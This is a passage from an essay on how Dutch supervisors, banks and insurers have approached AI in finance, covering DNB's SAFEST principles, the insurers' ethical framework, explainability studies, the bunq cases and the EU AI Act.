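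Van der Burgt had already moved towards this in principle 16, which lets a firm justify choosing accuracy over explainability, though this does not override the stricter requirements for capital models. Other supervisors were also stricter. Prenio and Yong report that the European insurance authority, EIOPA, wanted insurers to strive for explainable algorithms in high-impact uses even if this reduced performance.

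### The insurers' own framework

The Dutch Association of Insurers (Verbond van Verzekeraars) does not appear to have published a reply to DNB. Between December 2019 and April 2020 it drew up its own rules, the *Ethisch Kader* (2020), which have bound its members since 1 January 2021. The framework's thirty norms are arranged under the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, and it does not use DNB's SAFEST principles. In an explanatory note, *Toelichting Ethisch Kader* (2020), the association said that following the European list ensured that its own list was complete. It mentioned guidance from the AFM and DNB once, describing it as helpful.

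The association said it acted because the EU and Dutch politicians were considering further regulation, and because it believed that insurers could keep using new technology only if supervisors, legislators and the public trusted them with data. Members therefore promised to do more than the law requires and will not use a legal technique if it conflicts with the norms.

Some of the insurers' norms are stricter than DNB's principles. An insurer may not use an application if it cannot avoid or rule out unjustified discriminatory bias, whereas under principle 9 a firm should document and justify its trade-offs. Customers can always ask for human intervention and an explanation. The explanation should cover the main factors behind the decision and preferably what the customer could do to get a different one, which is more practical than anything DNB asks for. Insurers also promise to try to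 keep as many people insurable as possible. This addresses the concern about solidarity, which the AFM and DNB had described in their joint study as primarily a matter for the insurance sector.

The association avoided the banks' problem with the definition of AI by not defining it. The framework applies to all modern, data-driven decisions that affect customers' trust, including decisions on premiums, acceptance, fraud and claims. The association reasoned that discrimination is equally bad whether it comes from a neural network or from simple automation. This approach is close to what the NVB had recommended, since it starts from the activity and not the technology. But the first review of the framework found that it was still unclear which decisions were covered.

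Stichting toetsing verzekeraars, an independent foundation that checks whether insurers follow their codes, published the review as *Ethisch Kader voor datagedreven toepassingen* (2023). Of the association's 123 members, 86 obtained an exemption because they said they had no applications within the framework's scope. The foundation challenged some of them but largely left the decision to the insurers. It noticed that one insurer would include an application while another left out a seemingly similar one. It therefore could not say how well the sector as a whole complied, and advised the association to set concrete criteria.

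The foundation tested the other 37 insurers on 28 points, scoring each point 0, 1 or 2. An insurer passed if it had no zero on the points the foundation classed as essential. At first 34 passed. Two more passed after making improvements, and one declined a second test and so failed. No insurer had full marks on every point.

| Test point | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
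| Human oversight of applications | 0 | 1 | 34 | 2 |
| Testing for discriminatory bias before use | 1 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Knowledge among directors and internal supervisors | 6 | 23 | 8 | 0 |
| Training for staff who check applications | 25 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Insurers scored lowest on training, the subject of DNB's principles 13 to 15. The foundation partly blamed the framework for not making clear what training each group of staff needed. It also noted that insurers could introduce an application without top management deciding that its use was ethical. Directors might then not know the application existed. The finding concerns insurers, not banks, but it makes DNB's emphasis on the board look more reasonable than the NVB thought.

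### The case for supervising how algorithms are made

Banks and insurers both accepted that people should oversee AI. Goudsmit and Teuwen (2020), in *Tussen data en theorie*, doubted that human oversight would do much good. Goudsmit taught compliance at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and Teuwen was a researcher at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They argued that once an organisation starts using an algorithm, it has only two ways to control the quality of decisions, and that both are too weak.

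The first is to have a person check each decision. People are bad at weighing several pieces of information, and irrelevant figures can sway even judges. Reviewers may also have interests of their own. American judges, for example, run more personal risk by granting bail than by refusing it. Goudsmit and Teuwen cite a study in which an algorithm that looked for disease in chest X-rays did better alone than together with an experienced radiologist. Prenio and Yong add that a reviewer may accept a model's result to avoid justifying a different one.

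The second is to check the algorithm periodically, but it may make many bad decisions before a check takes place. Complaints give little warning, because people rarely know that an algorithm has treated them wrongly. The check may also need data that organisations often do not record for privacy reasons, such as people's sex.

Goudsmit and Teuwen therefore wanted supervisors to look at how an organisation makes an algorithm, from the first statement of the problem to its introduction. The choices people make during this process determine later decisions, and many of them only look technical. American hospitals, for example, used an algorithm to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to good care, so their care cost less, and the algorithm underestimated their health risks. Checking individual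 results would reveal this slowly, whereas someone who knew the hospitals might have questioned the use of cost at the start.

They also compared explainability to a map. Mercator's projection of 1569 preserves angles, which sailors needed, but is useless for comparing the areas of countries. No flat map can preserve both angles and areas. In the same way, an organisation should decide what users need to understand about a model and tell them where the usual interpretation is wrong.

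Such choices require engineers and managers to talk to each other, and Goudsmit and Teuwen saw the SAFEST principles partly as an opportunity for them to do so. They thought there were already plenty of principles and academic papers, and asked for a practical guide that developers and supervisors would write together. It would extend CRISP-DM, a step-by-step data-mining method from the 1990s that many organisations still use. Supervisors could eventually test how well a firm had followed the process.

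DNB could reply that its principles already cover much of this. It asks firms to involve experts in development, justify their performance measures and set criteria for acceptable outcomes in advance. But the principles do not put these steps in order or specify who should take part in each, and a guide would add both. The evidence against human review is also less general than the essay suggests. A radiologist looks at the same X-ray as the algorithm, whereas a loan officer who reviews a refusal under principle 8 may see an applicant's new employment contract that was not in the model's data.

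A good process cannot replace later checks, because a carefully developed credit model may still fail when the economy changes. Goudsmit and Teuwen therefore ask developers to decide in advance which events should lead to a review or to the model's withdrawal. In the insurers' review, the foundation gave 34 of 37 insurers full marks for human oversight, but it mainly checked whether controls existed and only to a limited extent whether they worked. A supervisor who tested only whether a firm had followed the right steps could likewise miss controls that did not work.

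## The points in dispute and what later practice showed

DNB was still consulting institutions on the principles after the comment period closed, according to its announcement of 22 January 2020 (DNB, 2020). A report on the outcome was promised for 2020 in van der Burgt's paper, but none was found for that year or any later one.

The discussion moved to the iForum, where DNB and firms explore new technology together. DNB and the AFM had planned a project on explainability with four banks, according to DNB's *iPanel Derde bijeenkomst* (2020), the papers for a September meeting of the forum's panel. At that meeting the NVB repeated its objection to separate Dutch rules, but also wanted the supervisors to clarify what explainability, transparency and fairness required.

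*Meer ruimte voor innovatie* (Engbers, 2022) presented DNB's plan to work out the three most important SAFEST principles with the sector, the AFM and the Dutch data protection authority, so that firms would know how much room they had to innovate. DNB's roadmap paired soundness with payment institutions, fairness with banks and explainability with insurers.

The plan failed within months. A progress report in DNB's *iPanel Bijeenkomst 6 juli 2022* (2022) lists "stopping the focus on SAFEST principles" (translated from Dutch) among the quarter's setbacks. Firms wanted clear frameworks, but DNB wanted to share examples of how firms used AI. DNB had also paused the explainability work with insurers because of the EU AI Act, then still a proposal. It turned to technical topics and closer work with research institutions.

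### Separate principles or existing rules

DNB moved much closer to the banks' view that existing rules already covered most of the risks, which had been their main objection. *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision*, a joint report by DNB and AFM from April 2024, describes supervisory standards as "technology-agnostic", which is what the NVB had meant by technology-neutral. The report mentions the 2019 principles once, in a footnote, and does not use the name SAFEST.

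The two supervisors still expected to need further guidance and, in some areas, specific rules. Firms in several sectors had told the supervisors they needed shared definitions of fairness and explainability. Principle 9 had let each firm define fairness for itself, which made it easy to accept in 2019, but five years later DNB and AFM found that firms' policies rested on varying interpretations. The NVB's view on ethics had more support, since most of the firms interviewed sent questions about AI to their existing ethics committees rather than creating new ones.

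Some general rules also need adapting before they can be applied to software. The Dutch rules on financial advice, for instance, were written for advisers who met customers in person. A later addition requires whoever is responsible for an automated advice system to be qualified to give the same advice in person. The firm must test the system before using it and check regularly that the advice fits what the customer has told it.

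The rules on consumer credit have changed more. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention if their creditworthiness assessment includes automated processing of personal data. Principle 8 went further than the data protection regulation on this point in 2019, but European law now largely matches it for consumer loans.

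Knot took up the same question in a speech in Moldova on 11 July 2024. He spoke as chair of the FSB as well as president of DNB, so the speech is not simply a statement of Dutch policy. He described many of AI's risks as "strikingly similar to traditional financial risks" and said that supervisors already had frameworks for assessing concentration and dependence on suppliers. He thought Europeans tended to look at the risks of innovation and Americans at the opportunities. He called for "a slightly more American attitude" and warned that adopting AI too slowly was also a risk.

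Parts of the speech fit this reassuring view less well. Knot noted that the many applications of generative AI seemed to rest on "perhaps just three or four" underlying models. He also cited studies in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together without communicating. A supervisor can ask one bank how it would cope if its supplier failed, but it is less clear which existing rule applies when several firms' systems, each working as intended, together produce a bad result. At the time, the FSB was analysing such risks but not developing policy.

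Supervisors may also have reason to address AI explicitly even where existing rules suffice. In March 2023 DNB surveyed 2,256 members of a household panel. About a quarter were positive about financial firms' use of AI and 22 per cent were negative, but 62 per cent said they would be more positive if someone supervised it. Only 6 per cent had a good idea of how much their own bank used AI. These results support telling the public that supervision exists, but they do not show that people care whether the supervisor uses special principles or general ones.

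### How much explanation is enough

The explainability project went ahead with three banks, the NVB and the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, and led to DNB's *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector* in 2021. The researchers started from a list of ten types of explanation. Some concern the model, such as the reasons for an outcome or the data used for training. Others concern the organisation around it, such as who is accountable and how the firm trains the staff who explain decisions. In interviews that Kuiper and colleagues also wrote about, supervisors and banks said which types a supervisor needed for each of three uses of AI.

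| Use of AI | Interviewed | Types the supervisor wanted | Types all banks thought relevant | Types on which banks differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | AFM, two banks | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit risk | DNB, one bank | 10 | 6 | n/a |
| Money laundering | DNB, two banks | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The supervisors wanted all the information, and the banks remarked that this could look like micromanagement. DNB acknowledged that the disagreement was partly about definitions. A supervisor may ask any bank who is accountable for a process, and it is debatable whether the answer counts as explaining an AI model. They also disagreed on more central matters. The bank interviewed about credit risk did not think the supervisor needed the reasons for individual outcomes or information on the model's accuracy. The counts show where people disagreed, but there were too few interviews to show how common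 each view was.

For consumer credit, the AFM concluded that an AI application must be 100 per cent accurate, because lenders must comply in every case with the lending standards, which protect people from borrowing too much. No model that predicts defaults can be that accurate. A bank can meet the legal requirement more simply by using fixed rules to check each loan against the lending standards, and the model only for the rest of the assessment. One of the banks took a similar approach, running a model based on customers' transactions alongside its traditional one. The combination led to fewer defaults.

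In credit risk, the law largely settled how much explanation was enough. The model discussed was one that a bank used to calculate the capital it must hold against its mortgages. It had only 10 to 15 variables and used logistic regression, as did the credit risk models of all the institutions in the study. If p is a customer's probability of default and x₁ to xₖ are the variables, the model has the form

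ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each b is a fixed weight. Raising x₁ by one multiplies the odds of default by e to the power b₁, whatever the other variables are. Suppose x₁ counts missed payments and b₁ is 0.7. Each missed payment then roughly doubles the odds, so a customer with a 5 per cent chance of default moves to about 9.6 per cent. A supervisor can read a model like this from a single page. The price is that it treats a missed payment the same way for every customer, unless someone has thought of an exception and added it.

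To replace such a model, a bank must run the new one as a shadow model, alongside the one it relies on, for at least three years before it can get approval. The first bank to propose a new AI method can also expect to wait at least a year and a half for the decision. The bank in the study thought more advanced AI would probably perform better but was reluctant to go through this process.

European rules require banks to group borrowers in a way that third parties can understand and to produce estimates that are "plausible and intuitive". DNB and AFM pointed out in 2024 that AI sometimes gives estimates that are not intuitive but turn out to be better. They thought the rules might have to change if such models proved their worth. The NVB's 2019 request that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better models was therefore reasonable, but DNB alone could not grant it for capital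 models.

For money laundering checks, one bank used machine learning to filter the output of its older rule-based system, score customers and look for unusual patterns. It reported fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases. DNB allowed any type of model that the bank could explain internally and to DNB, but had not defined a sufficient explanation. This gives banks flexibility, but they learn whether an explanation is good enough only when DNB examines it.

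Even where firms were free to use complex models, those interviewed for the 2024 report preferred simple ones, especially for risky activities. They did so even if an advanced model gave better results. Several rejected black-box models on principle, and some avoided complex models because they did not know how supervisors would react. DNB and the AFM doubted that firms would stay this cautious under competitive pressure.

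### The bunq case

One bank tested DNB's view of its technology in court. On 18 July 2019, a week before it published the principles, DNB ordered the online bank bunq to change how it checked customers for money laundering. Banks must establish what a customer intends to use an account for, but bunq did not ask most private customers. Instead, it used data analysis and AI to build a "regular user profile". Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives the example of an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. Bunq gave new customers this profile and asked questions only when someone's behaviour stopped fitting it.

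DNB objected that bunq assumed a purpose instead of establishing one, and found out the actual purpose only afterwards, by watching transactions. The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such cases, rejected this objection on 18 October 2022. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* explains that the law requires a bank to know enough to assess the risk, but does not prescribe how. A reasoned assumption based on data could be enough. Because the profiles were acceptable, DNB could not fault bunq's monitoring merely for using the same profile for so many people.

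After the ruling, bunq (2022) announced a landmark victory for modern technology, while DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) began with the breaches DNB had proved. Bunq had not adequately investigated where customers' money came from or who ultimately owned its corporate customers, and it had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, such as ministers, who pose a higher risk of corruption.

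The judgment establishes that a technology-neutral law can protect a firm that uses AI, because a supervisor may not read its own preferred method into the law. This strengthens the NVB's case for such laws. But the tribunal was applying the anti-money laundering act and did not rule on how explainable or fair a model must be. It also did not approve everything bunq did with its technology, as a later fine showed.

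### Whether human review catches mistakes

Principles 3 and 10 rely on people to review or monitor important models. Goudsmit and Teuwen thought this would do little good, but the financial firms that spoke to DNB and AFM for the 2024 report considered it important to keep a human in the loop. The banks in the 2021 study asked whether having one could justify weaker explainability requirements.

The study's examples are a reason for caution. One bank's model marked mortgages with traffic-light colours for the staff who handled the files. The bank decided not to show these employees fully how the model worked, in case they gamed it. That may be sensible, but an employee who doesn't know what caused an amber light would find it hard to notice that the cause is wrong. At another bank, about 350 analysts followed up signals from its money laundering models. They saw which features had mattered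 most and consulted other sources, so they could judge each customer's case properly, but separate quality analysts generally assessed the quality of the models' output.

On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failures between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq's monitoring system produced alerts about high-risk customers, but the bank investigated some of them too superficially or not at all. It also could not show why it had reported one transaction to the authorities and not another with similar characteristics. The fine is based on four customer files, and bunq took the matter to court in November 2025. The fine does not conflict with the 2022 judgment, which was about how bunq formed its picture of a customer, not what it did when that picture no longer fitted.

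Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to see than the missed warnings in these cases. DNB and AFM gave the example of a model that never receives health data but learns to use payments for medical treatment in its place. To check for this, the bank needs the sensitive data it kept out of the model, but data protection law generally forbids processing such data. The AI Act makes an exception, under strict conditions, for detecting and correcting bias, which partly removes an obstacle to the bias reviews in principle 10.

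Individual review is more useful when a rule is too crude. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered the case of a bank that required account applicants to have a home address in the Netherlands, which put people of other nationalities at a disadvantage. The requirement could be a legitimate measure against money laundering, but automatic rejection went too far, because an applicant might have another way to show that the risk was low. A staff member who listens to that applicant can correct the decision.

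### Dutch or European rules

The NVB wanted European rules if there had to be new ones, and by 2024 DNB and the AFM agreed that clarification should preferably come at European level. The EU AI Act provides much of that clarification. It classes two financial uses as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Firms that use them must also assess their effect on people's fundamental rights. Firms that already follow financial rules on internal governance count as partly compliant.

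The Act lists high-risk uses, whereas DNB's grid classifies applications by purpose and materiality. Under the Act, a model that decides on consumer loans is high-risk even if loans are a tiny part of the bank's business, so the bank does not have to weigh its own continuity against the applicant's interests. But a list of uses has gaps that a grid does not. Neither of the two high-risk uses covers car insurance, although a pricing model that uses driving data can matter a good deal to a customer who pays more because of it. The Act encourages firms to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily for other uses, which DNB and the AFM support. The Dutch insurers' ethical framework also partly fills the gap, since it covers premiums of every kind.

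The AI Act also reaches companies that DNB could not. Under financial law, a supplier of AI has to meet supervisors' requirements only indirectly, through its contract with a bank or insurer. The Act places duties on the supplier itself, including an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Developers of general-purpose models have to give companies that build these models into their own products the information they need to use them safely. Developers of the largest models have extra duties. These rules address dependence on a few technology companies better than anything DNB could have asked of Dutch banks.

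Supervision will still be divided. The AI Act assigns high-risk systems in financial services to the existing financial supervisors unless a country chooses otherwise, and in 2024 DNB and the AFM expected to divide the work as they do now. The data protection authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure coordinate across sectors. The European Central Bank supervises the soundness of the largest banks, including their use of AI, but has no supervisory role under the Act. A large Dutch bank may therefore have to explain a single credit model to several authorities. The NVB had hoped to avoid this when it asked them to agree on an approach.

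Lenders and insurers will also have to wait for the Act's main requirements. When DNB and the AFM wrote their report, they expected most of the Act's provisions to apply two years after publication. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties will apply to credit scoring and to life and health insurance from 2 December 2027. In the first half of 2022, more than five years before that date, DNB had paused its work on explainability with insurers because of the Act.
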